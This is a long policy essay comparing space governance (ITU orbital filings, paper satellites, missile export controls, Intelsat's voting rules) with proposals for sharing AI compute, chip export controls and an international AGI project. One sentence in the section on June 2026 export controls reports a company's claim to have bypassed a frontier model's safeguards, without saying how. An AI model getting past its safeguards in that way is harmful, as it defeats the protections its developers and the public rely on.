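Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, found another way for a latecomer to benefit. In the late 1980s it filed for 16 geostationary positions under the first-come, first-served rule. It had no satellites and planned to rent the positions to foreign operators through a company partly owned by the king's daughter. Intelsat objected that Tonga was trading in a shared resource. Tonga reduced its claim to six positions and offered to rent each one for about $2 million a year. In 1993 an Indonesian company put a satellite in one of them, and the two governments had to negotiate a settlement.

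Richer countries were also filing for more than they needed, because filing cost little and a place in the queue might prove useful. Engineers call these surplus filings "paper satellites". An ITU document for the 2015 conference describes one method, in which governments renewed their preliminary notices every 18 months, which left later applicants unsure what they would have to work around. It also notes that no rule required a government to withdraw a filing it no longer planned to use.

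Governments tried several remedies. From 1997 they required many operators to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company. They also introduced filing fees, and the ITU can cancel a filing if nobody pays. But the fees were meant to recover the ITU's costs. For one geostationary satellite they come to tens of thousands of Swiss francs, very little compared with the price of the satellite.

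The requirement to keep a satellite in position for 90 days also has a loophole, because an operator can move an old satellite between positions and keep the rights to both for a time. According to a headline in Space Intel Report, the ITU found that 28 per cent of geostationary satellites launched since 2015 had been used to help register networks at other positions.

Low orbits made the problem worse, because a single satellite could secure the frequencies for a system of thousands. In 2019 governments agreed on deployment milestones for large constellations in certain frequency bands. According to the ITU's announcement, operators must launch 10 per cent of their satellites within two years of the end of the original seven-year limit, half within five years and all within seven.

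### Ten thousand satellites under the milestones

Suppose a government files for 10,000 satellites on 1 January 2027.

| Deadline | Satellites needed | If the operator falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Year 7 (January 2034) | 1 | It loses the filing |
| Year 9 (January 2036) | 1,000 | The ITU cuts the system to ten times the number in orbit |
| Year 12 (January 2039) | 5,000 | The ITU cuts it to twice the number in orbit |
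| Year 14 (January 2041) | 10,000 | The ITU cuts it to the number in orbit |

An operator that had claimed 10,000 satellites but had only 600 in orbit in year 9 would keep the right to a system of 6,000, and would then need 3,000 in orbit by year 12. It would lose its claim to the other 4,000 but could keep using the satellites it had launched. This penalty is easier to apply than outright cancellation because it doesn't cut off customers.

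The milestones come late, however. An operator needs no satellites for the first seven years, and other operators may have to negotiate around its plans throughout that time. The required pace also rises steeply, from 1,000 satellites in the first nine years to 5,000 in the last two.

The ITU's April 2025 table gives results on the 10 per cent milestone for 12 filings. Seven had met it and five had not. One of Norway's filings for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, covered 4,408 satellites, of which 442 were counted as deployed, one more than required. A French filing for 5,538 satellites had one in orbit and needed another 553 within four months.

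Operators can ask the Radio Regulations Board, a group of 12 specialists elected by ITU members, for more time. The ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records several of the Board's decisions from that July. The Board refused Australia two more years for a communications satellite that was running four years late, because the operator had knowingly chosen a complex design on an unproven platform. Liechtenstein had received a waiver after missing the 10 per cent milestone for a system of 288 satellites, partly because it had a plan to meet the next one. When it missed that one too and blamed a rocket failure, the Board asked for more evidence. In November, Space Intel Report reported that Open Cosmos, a European company that uses Liechtenstein's frequencies, had won an extension but lost half its planned constellation.

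Several developing countries that arrived late have asked for extensions because they are poor, but the Board says it has no power to grant extensions on that ground until a radio conference adopts criteria for them. It also noted with regret that nobody had yet done the studies needed to write those criteria.

### Rwanda's 327,320 satellites and China's 193,428

The ITU received a filing from Rwanda for 327,320 satellites on 21 September 2021, according to Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021). McDowell, an astronomer who tracks launches, guessed that Rwanda aimed to stop Americans from owning all of low orbit. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) reports that Rwanda's government said filings were essential to keep future launches possible.

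Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023) reports that E-Space, a private company led by satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler, had filed through Rwanda and launched three demonstration satellites in 2022. As in Tonga, a foreign business benefited most from a latecomer country's place in the queue.

If the milestones apply to Rwanda's frequencies, Rwanda will need 32,732 satellites in orbit by September 2030. If it had only three by then, it would keep the right to a system of 30.

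China filed for about 203,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025. Two equal systems, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 193,428 of them. CGTN reports that a newly registered national research institute filed for both. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that the numbers are too large to be a near-term deployment plan, and the pace required by the milestones supports this. China would need 19,343 satellites from the two systems in orbit by the end of 2034, more than all the active satellites now in low orbits. It would have to launch the last 96,714 in two years, or about 130 a day.

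Grey's description of such filings as a state weapon is harder to prove. China may just want a place in the queue, as Rwanda does, and SpaceX plans a far larger system. A filing from December 2025 can stay in the queue until December 2032 without a launch, whatever the motive behind it. The ITU could deter inflated filings sooner by charging a deposit for each satellite and refunding it after launch.

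Governments can change the rules at the next World Radiocommunication Conference, in Shanghai. The ITU has scheduled the conference and a preparatory assembly for 11 October to 12 November 2027. *China's Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (Via Satellite, 2026) reports that American satellite executives worry about China's influence as host.

The ITU's agenda includes equitable access to four frequency bands between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz. Satellite operators have only begun to use these bands, so governments could reserve capacity for latecomers before many companies have invested in the bands. Taking capacity back from established operators would be much harder.

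### Jamming and unlicensed service

The Board has real power over the master register. In July 2026 it cancelled the frequencies of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, after China failed to answer a request and two reminders for proof that the satellite was still working. China lost its legal claim to the frequencies, but the cancellation did not require anyone to switch off equipment.

The Board can do much less about an unlawful signal. Iran has complained since 2023 that people use Starlink terminals on its territory without a licence. SpaceX can disable terminals remotely, and the Board has urged the United States and Norway, which made the filings for Starlink, to ensure that SpaceX does so. Neither government replied to the latest complaint. Iran asked the Board to suspend Starlink's frequencies, but the Board concluded that it had no power to suspend them. Many people outside Iran's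 government will welcome this, because the terminals let Iranians get around censorship, but the rule that a satellite service needs the consent of the country it serves also protects democracies.

India, for example, found Starlink operating illegally in 2021, before the country had licensed the service, according to Altagrove. Lasers between the satellites let Starlink serve places far from its ground stations, so a country can't keep it out by refusing to host a ground station. The 2027 conference will consider new limits on unlicensed terminals. Transfinite's *WRC 2027 Agenda Item Details* says the ITU is studying how a country could exclude a service from its territory without disrupting it elsewhere.

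Deliberate jamming is even harder to resolve. In July 2026 Russia complained that someone in Ukraine was jamming its Yamal 402 communications satellite, and the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules and investigate. Lithuania complained of interference with satellite navigation and mobile phones near its border with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports, and the Board could only urge Russia to stop the interference.

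Most operators follow ITU procedures anyway, because a signal that interferes with a neighbour's often suffers interference in return. They also need a licence from their own government, and investors want to know that the frequencies are secure. None of this restrains a military unit that wants to cause interference. Publicity sometimes helps in less hostile cases. After Britain reported interference with a shortwave frequency that the BBC uses, it monitored the frequency daily from March 2026 and detected none. China's own checks also found none.

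### Why compute is different from radio frequencies

AI developers have no equivalent of radio interference. A training run in Texas doesn't disrupt one in Shanghai, so neither developer has a technical reason to tell the other its plans. They compete for chips, electricity and engineers mostly by paying for them, though export controls stop some buyers.

There is also only one geostationary orbit, whereas factories make more AI chips every year and the old ones soon become outdated. A company that bought the best chips in 2020 doesn't hold chips that others need today. Its advantage comes from its staff, its customers and its ability to pay for the next generation of chips.

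Compute is nevertheless very unequally distributed. The UN panel puts the United States' share at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. The panel counted only the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its figures don't show who uses them. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, but it then depends on the chips' owner and the owner's government.

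### Reserving a share of compute for every country

According to Tanner and colleagues, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. One way to provide it would be to reserve computing power for each country, as the satellite plans reserve orbital positions.

Suppose the world's large AI data centres contain the equivalent of 10 million chips like those in the earlier examples, and governments reserve 1 per cent of them, or 100,000 chips, for 190 countries.

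| How the countries use the chips | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Each country trains its own model | 526 | About 15 years |
| All of them share one training run | 100,000 | 29 days |

A national share of 526 chips would be useless for frontier training, though it could run existing models for a country's universities and hospitals. The southern African states reached a similar conclusion about national shares for satellites when they filed together. If countries pooled their chips, someone would have to decide which projects came first, and 190 governments might find it difficult to agree.

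Compute would also be harder to reserve than frequencies. Nobody had bought the frequencies that governments divided up in the 1980s, and countries with satellite industries could still compete for others. Companies paid for today's AI chips and would expect compensation for giving them up. An unused frequency also keeps its value, whereas a chip left idle for ten years is nearly worthless. Governments should therefore reserve hours on current machines instead of particular chips, and let other countries use any hours left over.

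Even then, compute would solve only part of the problem. The UN panel attributes the AI divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, and that capacity also depends on infrastructure, skilled people and competent public services. A country without engineers could do little with its compute hours except rent them out, as Tonga did with its orbital positions. That might still be worthwhile if the public received the money.

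### Use-it-or-lose-it rules for AI

Owners of AI chips seldom need a deadline to start using them, because idle chips lose money. Companies are more likely to hoard places in the queue for electricity connections. A developer that hasn't chosen a site can ask several power companies for a connection, much as governments filed for satellites they might never build.

Deposits and minimum payments seem to work in queues for grid power. In 2025 Ohio's regulator allowed the power company AEP Ohio to charge new large data centres for at least 85 per cent of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Unlike the ITU's milestones, the charge made companies consider the cost before they joined the queue.

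Governments should be more careful with rules that take away unused allocations if they ever limit training itself. A treaty that gave each country a quota of training compute would create a scarcity that doesn't exist now. Countries would have a reason to claim large quotas early, even for models that nobody planned to train. Taking away unused quotas would discourage this, but it would also push countries to train models just to keep their quotas, defeating the purpose of a treaty meant to slow development. The treaty could instead let countries keep unused quotas or return them for payment.

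### Verdict

The ITU's coordination procedure worked because operators follow it largely to protect their own signals, a condition AI lacks. The Bogotá claim failed. The plans of the 1980s worked as a reserve for latecomers, but they divided something that nobody owned and that kept its value while unused, whereas compute has owners and loses value when idle. Filing fees failed to stop paper satellites. Deployment milestones worked on some smaller constellations but have not been tested on filings as large as Rwanda's and China's, whose 10 per cent deadlines would fall in 2030 and 2034. Similar rules would suit the queue for data centre electricity, preferably with a deposit at the start. Governments that want to share compute with latecomers should begin with a common pool of computing hours, and with money to train the people who will use it.

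## Sharing the technology without spreading weapons

A reserved orbital position is no use to a country that can't get a satellite there. Countries with rockets promised these latecomers that everyone would benefit from space, but they also restricted exports of the technology needed to reach it, because the same technology could carry a warhead.

### Promises to share, from 1967 to 1996

In Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (UNOOSA), states agree to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". The drafters did not say how much benefit, for whom or by when, so a country that receives nothing would struggle to show that anyone broke the rule. Nearly 60 years later, Töpfer (2026) was still working towards a comprehensive interpretation of the clause in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*.

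Governments tried to be more specific in the 1979 Moon Agreement, whose parties treat the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind". Under this principle, countries manage a resource together. It rules out the unilateral use allowed on the high seas, where any country may fish without asking the others as long as it respects their right to do the same. Article 11 requires the parties to set up a regime for mining the Moon when mining is "about to become feasible", a phrase quoted in a 2019 United Nations paper. They would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had helped to explore the Moon, but the drafters left the actual shares to be decided later.

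This put off investors, since a mining company would have to spend heavily before it knew how much it could keep. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against the agreement. Its lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, told a Senate subcommittee in 1980 that the agreement was hostile to free enterprise and private property. The United States never signed, while France and India signed but never ratified. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving, six months after it joined the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon. It left a year later, and 17 parties remain. Nobody has mined the Moon commercially, so the parties have never had to set up the regime. American law has let companies own what they mine in space since 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

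Developing countries tried again in COPUOS in the 1990s, when several of them proposed principles that would have put more pressure on rich countries to share technology. In December 1996, the General Assembly adopted a milder declaration, whose title mentions taking "particular account" of developing countries' needs. But the declaration leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in joint projects, so a country with rockets can comply with it while sharing very little.

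### Free rides to orbit

The UN's practical programmes have given newcomers more concrete help. In 2015 UNOOSA and the Japanese space agency started KiboCUBE, which offers developing countries free launches for satellites about 10 centimetres across. By January 2023 Japan had released five of these satellites from its part of the International Space Station, for teams in Kenya, Guatemala, Mauritius, Moldova and Indonesia. The first four were their countries' first satellites. In 2019 UNOOSA and China chose nine experiments, involving 17 countries, for the Chinese space station.

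These numbers are small. In 2025 alone, states registered more than 500 times as many objects as KiboCUBE released in its first eight years. But the method is sound, because the teams learn to build and operate a satellite while Japan and China keep control of the rockets.

A country that depends on another country's rocket has to accept that country's terms. In the early 1970s France and West Germany wanted an American launch for Symphonie, their experimental communications satellite. The United States agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially, since it would then have competed with Intelsat. This was one reason European governments approved their own launcher, Ariane, in 1973. By the late 1980s Ariane was a leading carrier of commercial satellites.

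### The 500-kilogram rule

In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. The regime is an informal understanding, and each member applies it through its own export licences. It now has 35 members, including Russia, which joined in 1995. China has never been a member.

The strictest controls apply to any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to its main parts, such as stages and engines. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting these, and they do not export the factories to make them. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was far enough to matter in a regional war.

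Nearly every satellite launcher exceeds this threshold. Ignoring air resistance, the speed needed to land a payload a given distance away is about:

√(9.8 × 300,000 metres) ≈ 1,700 metres per second

Reaching orbit requires a speed of about 7,800 metres per second, and therefore about 20 times as much energy per kilogram as a 300-kilometre flight. A rocket that can put even a small satellite into orbit can usually carry a much heavier payload 300 kilometres.

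The members say they do not mean to impede civilian space programmes that cannot contribute to weapons. India's example shows how hard it is to identify such programmes. In 1980 India launched a 35-kilogram satellite on its own rocket, the SLV-3, and in 1989 it used the same first stage in its Agni missile. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had trained at NASA in the 1960s and led the launcher project, also ran the missile programme.

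### Countries that could not buy what they wanted

In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and their efficiency helps lift heavy satellites towards geostationary orbit. The United States objected that the sale broke the missile regime's rules, though neither India nor Russia was a member, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both countries' space agencies. Russia wanted American space business, and in 1993 it agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology to make them.

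India had to develop its own cryogenic engine, which failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. Sanctions contributed to the delay, as did Indian police, who arrested the project's head in 1994 on false spying charges. The engine's liquid hydrogen fuel is poorly suited to missiles because it boils at −253°C, so crews have to load it shortly before launch. India tested a solid-fuelled missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in 2012, before its cryogenic engine worked, so the sanctions had probably delayed its communications satellites more than its weapons.

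Suppliers had better reason to worry about Brazil, because a group of Brazilian rocket engineers went to help Iraq with missiles in 1989. Members of the regime refused to supply parts for Brazil's satellite launcher. Brazil joined the regime in 1995, but the launcher's first two launches failed, and in 2003 a third rocket caught fire on the pad, killing 21 people. A shortage of money also hurt the project, and Brazil cancelled the launcher in 2016 without having reached orbit.

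South Korea accepted American limits on its missiles in 1979 and joined the regime in 2001. It bought the lower stage of its first satellite launcher from Russia, which kept Korean engineers away from the technology. That rocket reached orbit on its third attempt, in 2013. The Koreans then built their own engines, and in 2022 they put satellites into orbit on a rocket they had designed entirely themselves.

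China faced a different restriction from 2011, when the US Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with it without specific permission. Congress has renewed the bar ever since. The bar did not stop China's space programme, which finished its own space station in 2022 and brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. It can hardly have started the programme either, though people often cite these achievements as proof that exclusion backfired. China's leaders had approved a plan leading to a space station in 1992, and China had launched its first astronaut in 2003.

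Argentina did better by giving way. In the early 1990s it abandoned the Condor II missile, which Egypt and Iraq had also backed, and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. NASA then launched several Argentine satellites, including one in 2011 that carried an American instrument to measure ocean salinity. Argentina's government wanted good relations with Washington anyway, and no written agreement made the launches a reward for giving up the missile. Even so, this is the closest example in space governance of a successful bargain in which a country accepted restraint in return for access.

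Denying countries the technology therefore both delayed and spurred their programmes. It seems to have worked best where a country was short of money or only moderately interested, as in Brazil and Argentina. India and South Korea had money, engineers and a strong wish for independence, and they built what they couldn't buy. The controls also depended on every important supplier taking part. North Korea did not, and sold missiles or missile technology to Iran and Pakistan.

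### Chips are easier to deny than models

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like rocket engines, because they are physical, hard to make and available from few suppliers. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries. The Trump administration tried to stop this on 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

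A new rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. Data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips. The rule also formally replaced a Biden-era one that the government had stopped enforcing in 2025. After enforcement stopped and before the new rule was issued, billions of dollars' worth of chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne.

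Because American companies are exempt, the five countries can still have AI data centres without a licence, as long as an American company keeps control of the machines. This resembles a launch service more than the sale of a rocket. Brazil, which could not buy rocket parts in the 1990s, may see it as another refusal.

US officials have been divided over how much technology to deny China. The Treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to put a Singapore-based cloud company on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department had not. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has stopped selling them to China even though it has American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi did not settle the dispute over chips when they met in Shenzhen, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness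 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China's much smaller share of the world's top computing power suggests that denial has had some effect, though the United States was ahead before the controls began. AI is now developing so fast that even a shorter delay than India's can matter. Its value depends on how governments and companies use the time. Anthropic, for example, first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others could attack it.

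Export controls can't do much about a model whose weights anyone can download. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued in June that Chinese systems would probably match Anthropic's Fable 5 within months and were entirely beyond American export controls. If so, refusing a country a particular American model delays it by months at most, because it can then use a Chinese model instead.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's models

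The US government tried withholding finished AI models from foreigners in June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls now applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 everywhere outside the United States, and to their use by foreigners inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

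The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the EU had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days. The controls also shut out foreign cyber defenders and AI safety institutes, who could have helped find the model's weaknesses. CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* notes that China had reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway.

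The eighteen-day interruption may have done lasting harm to another American policy. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has promoted the export of complete packages of American chips, tools and models to friendly countries. Dean Ball, who proposed the private certifiers discussed earlier and once advised the administration, said officials had shown their willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, adds that other countries already wanted more control over their own AI. They now have a reason to build their own systems, as Europe did with its Ariane rocket.

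### What Washington and Beijing offer

At the G7 summit that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models. This would be valuable because they would be the best models available. But the US government would choose the partners, and a partner would have little protection if the government reversed its decision.

China's offer is broader and less exclusive. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (July 2026) promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI centres run with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. He also called for more open-source AI. The number of training places is modest, at fewer than eight per country per year if divided evenly among about 130 developing countries. Open-source models are worth more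 because the publisher can't take the weights back after releasing them.

| What the supplier shares | Space equivalent | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the supplier's computers | A launch on someone else's rocket | Yes, within hours |
| Chips | Finished rocket engines | Future deliveries only |
| Training for engineers | Training for engineers | No |
| Downloadable weights | None | No |

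Suppliers who fear misuse will prefer the first row, while latecomers who remember Symphonie, or June 2026, will prefer the last. A health ministry may also dislike sending patients' records through another country's computers.

### Capacity first or safety first

IT-Online and Tanner and colleagues both report that governments were the only group in the UN's 2026 consultations to rank capacity first, while most others chose safety. In their summary of the Global Dialogue that followed, the co-chairs stressed that countries need capacity and "not access alone" (UN digital technology office, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

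This does not mean that governments think AI is safe. Most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, so a safety agreement requires little of them today and may stop them from catching up later. Concern about falling behind isn't limited to poor countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a widening gap between the AI superpowers and both middle powers and developing countries.

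Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a framework for access, with regional centres, shared computing power, datasets in many languages and a voluntary trust fund. They put it in a separate annex from their framework for testing frontier models. Separating them makes each easier to negotiate, but rich countries could then adopt the testing rules and leave the fund empty. Space governance had the same defect, because the promise of benefit and the refusals to share technology were in separate texts, and no latecomer could point to a rule that linked them.

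### A bargain that latecomers could trust

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The many critics who say the nuclear powers have not kept their side can at least cite the treaty's text.

An AI bargain would also need to make access reliable. A country that sees a 5 per cent chance each year of its supplier cutting it off can expect about 20 years of access (1 ÷ 0.05). At 25 per cent, it can expect only four. If it needs eight years to build its own AI industry, it can rely on the supplier at the lower risk but should start building now at the higher one. Each sudden export ban leads other governments to raise their estimate of that risk, which makes restraint less attractive to them.

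| What the parties must settle | What space governance provided | Possible terms for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What latecomers receive | "Benefit", with no amount | A yearly number of computing hours and training places, and use of frontier models on suppliers' computers |
| What latecomers give up | No agreed exchange | Training runs above a compute limit, and reselling chips |
| What leaders give up | Nothing in return for latecomers' restraint | The same compute limit, with the same inspections |
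| Who can cut off access | Any supplier, at any time | A supplier can block a dangerous user at once, but needs a joint panel's approval to cut off a country |
| What happens if a supplier breaks its promise | Nothing | Another supplier provides the access, paid for from a deposit |

The United States would find the fourth row hardest to accept, because it would give foreigners a say over American exports. Both leading countries would find the third nearly as hard, but without it latecomers would be agreeing to stay behind permanently in return for a service.

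The bargain would also need both the United States and China as suppliers. If only the United States took part, a government that wanted to escape the conditions could turn to China, much as Iran turned to North Korea for missiles. The two countries would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish, but China has made open models a large part of its appeal to developing countries. They could start by letting anyone publish weaker models while keeping the most dangerous ones on their developers' computers.

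### Verdict

The promise in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty that space activity would benefit all countries was too vague for anyone to clearly break, so it was never tested, and the 1996 declaration contained even weaker commitments. The Moon Agreement failed to attract the countries most likely to mine the Moon. The UN's free launches worked on a small scale, and AI suppliers could take the same approach by letting countries use models hosted on the suppliers' computers. Missile export controls worked in some countries, under conditions that also hold for AI chips but not for published model weights. The 2011 law restricting NASA's cooperation with China failed if its purpose was to hold China back. Nobody offered a formal bargain of access to space technology in return for restraint, so that approach was never tested. Negotiators who want latecomers to accept limits on AI should put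 the limits and the access in the same agreement, and make it hard for any one supplier to withdraw.

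## Building the technology through one international organisation

In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, an organisation that built the first satellite network to carry telephone calls and television around the world. Its members jointly paid for and owned the satellites, and voted in proportion to their shares. A country that owns part of a satellite network is harder to cut off than one that only rents a channel on it. Some researchers now want governments to copy Intelsat for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work.

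### Why the United States wanted partners

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They recommended a global satellite communications system as well as a Moon landing. The United States was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, so it could hope for an early success with the satellite system.

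The United States had the money and technology to build a communications satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why it chose not to. The likely alternative to Intelsat was a private system run by AT&T, the owner of Telstar. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed much more expensive ground stations, and most of its international traffic ran between America and Europe. It therefore had little reason to serve poorer countries, where the US government was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The government also needed other countries to set aside radio frequencies and accept ground stations on their territory.

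American officials knew their advantage would shrink. In a February 1964 position paper, published in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". They expected the Europeans to let an American company run the system at first, in return for promises about the permanent arrangements. The Europeans insisted on negotiating as a bloc, so the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

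The United States also talked to the Soviet Union, but not urgently. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, suggested waiting until June 1964, when the talks with Europe would be far enough along to minimise the risks of Soviet participation. When the two sides met in Geneva, the Soviet delegates called parts of the plan discriminatory and questioned American majority control. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union did not join.

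### What members paid and what they received

Intelsat's manager was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Telecommunications companies held half of its shares and the public the other half, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT ran the system under a committee of Intelsat's members and hired other companies to build the satellites. It also cast the American vote, though the government could tell it how to vote. A secret memo in the US National Archives records that COMSAT advised voting for a European proposal on regional satellites and that an official was inclined to overrule it.

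The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding rules. Members expected to spend $200 million and divided both the cost and the ownership of the satellites by quota. The American quota of 61 per cent came to $122 million and Ireland's 0.35 per cent to $700,000.

Users then paid for the capacity they used. The charge covered running costs, repaid the cost of the satellites and gave investors a return. Suppose the part for investors came to $50 million a year, and a country with a 2 per cent quota used 4 per cent of the capacity. It would pay $2 million towards that part and get $1 million back. Heavy users therefore compensated members whose share of the investment was larger than their share of the use.

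Intelsat awarded contracts to the best bidder. It tried to spread the work among members according to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time.

Members, and companies in their countries, could also use inventions that came directly from this work without paying royalties, but only for the Intelsat system. The rule did not cover rockets, so a member could learn a good deal about building communications satellites without learning how to launch them, which was the knowledge most useful for missiles.

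Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### How Intelsat counted votes

Each member's votes matched its quota. Later members could together hold no more than 17 per cent of the votes, and every founder gave up votes in proportion to its own share as these members joined.

| Members | Votes in 1964 (%) | Votes once newcomers held the full 17% |
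|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The cap kept the American share above half, since 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6. (Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1 per cent, which would have allowed it to fall to 49.9.)

The committee tried to reach unanimous decisions and otherwise voted by simple majority, so the United States could settle routine matters alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 points on top of the American vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 points, so the United States also needed some European support. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could then delay such a decision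 but could not block it if the other three countries sided with the United States.

Newcomers slowly changed this balance. Once they held all 17 points, the United States could in theory have passed an important decision with their support and no European votes. In practice most decisions were unanimous, although members probably bargained with these numbers in mind.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in February 1973. The agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any board member's vote at 40 per cent. To pass an important decision, the United States now needed another 26.7 percentage points from at least three other board members. It also needed three allies to block one, because all but three board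 members could approve a decision regardless of their shares. COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979.

The United States could have kept its majority for longer. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, and the new agreement needed the support of members holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half, so it had a veto. The new agreement took effect three years later than planned, but the United States gave up its majority. It had promised permanent arrangements, and it probably expected Europe to build its own satellites if it refused. This is the best evidence from Intelsat that a leading country will share control, though the United States did so when its lead was shrinking.

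### Rivals, cables and privatisation

The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, so Moscow had less need for an international system.

Intelsat's own members became more serious competitors. At first the United States could restrain them by controlling technology and launches. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) allowed officials to refuse help to any foreign satellite system that conflicted with the single global one. Another memo in the National Archives called launch services "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. France and West Germany faced this policy when they sought a launch for their Symphonie satellite. Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, made the policy much harder to enforce.

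The 1973 agreement also allowed regional networks, and Intelsat's assembly could only make recommendations about them. Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat had to charge all its customers the same rate for the same service, so cutting prices on busy routes also reduced its earnings in poorer countries. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win other countries' support, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

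### An Intelsat for AGI

Drawing on this history, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that governments building AGI together could start with a few allies, sign an interim agreement, weight the votes and hire companies to do the work. They think such a project is feasible, but do not argue that governments should necessarily pursue it.

MacAskill worked out a more detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), while warning that the specifics were almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would divide the project's shares as follows:

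- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", which would have to avoid unauthorised large training runs and attacks on members;
- 23 per cent for sale to other countries, companies and individuals.

Members could not train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its permission. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

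The United States could decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. In the main text of the proposal, they would also need the support of two-thirds of the nine founders. The draft treaty at the end leaves out this important second requirement.

### One vote under both designs

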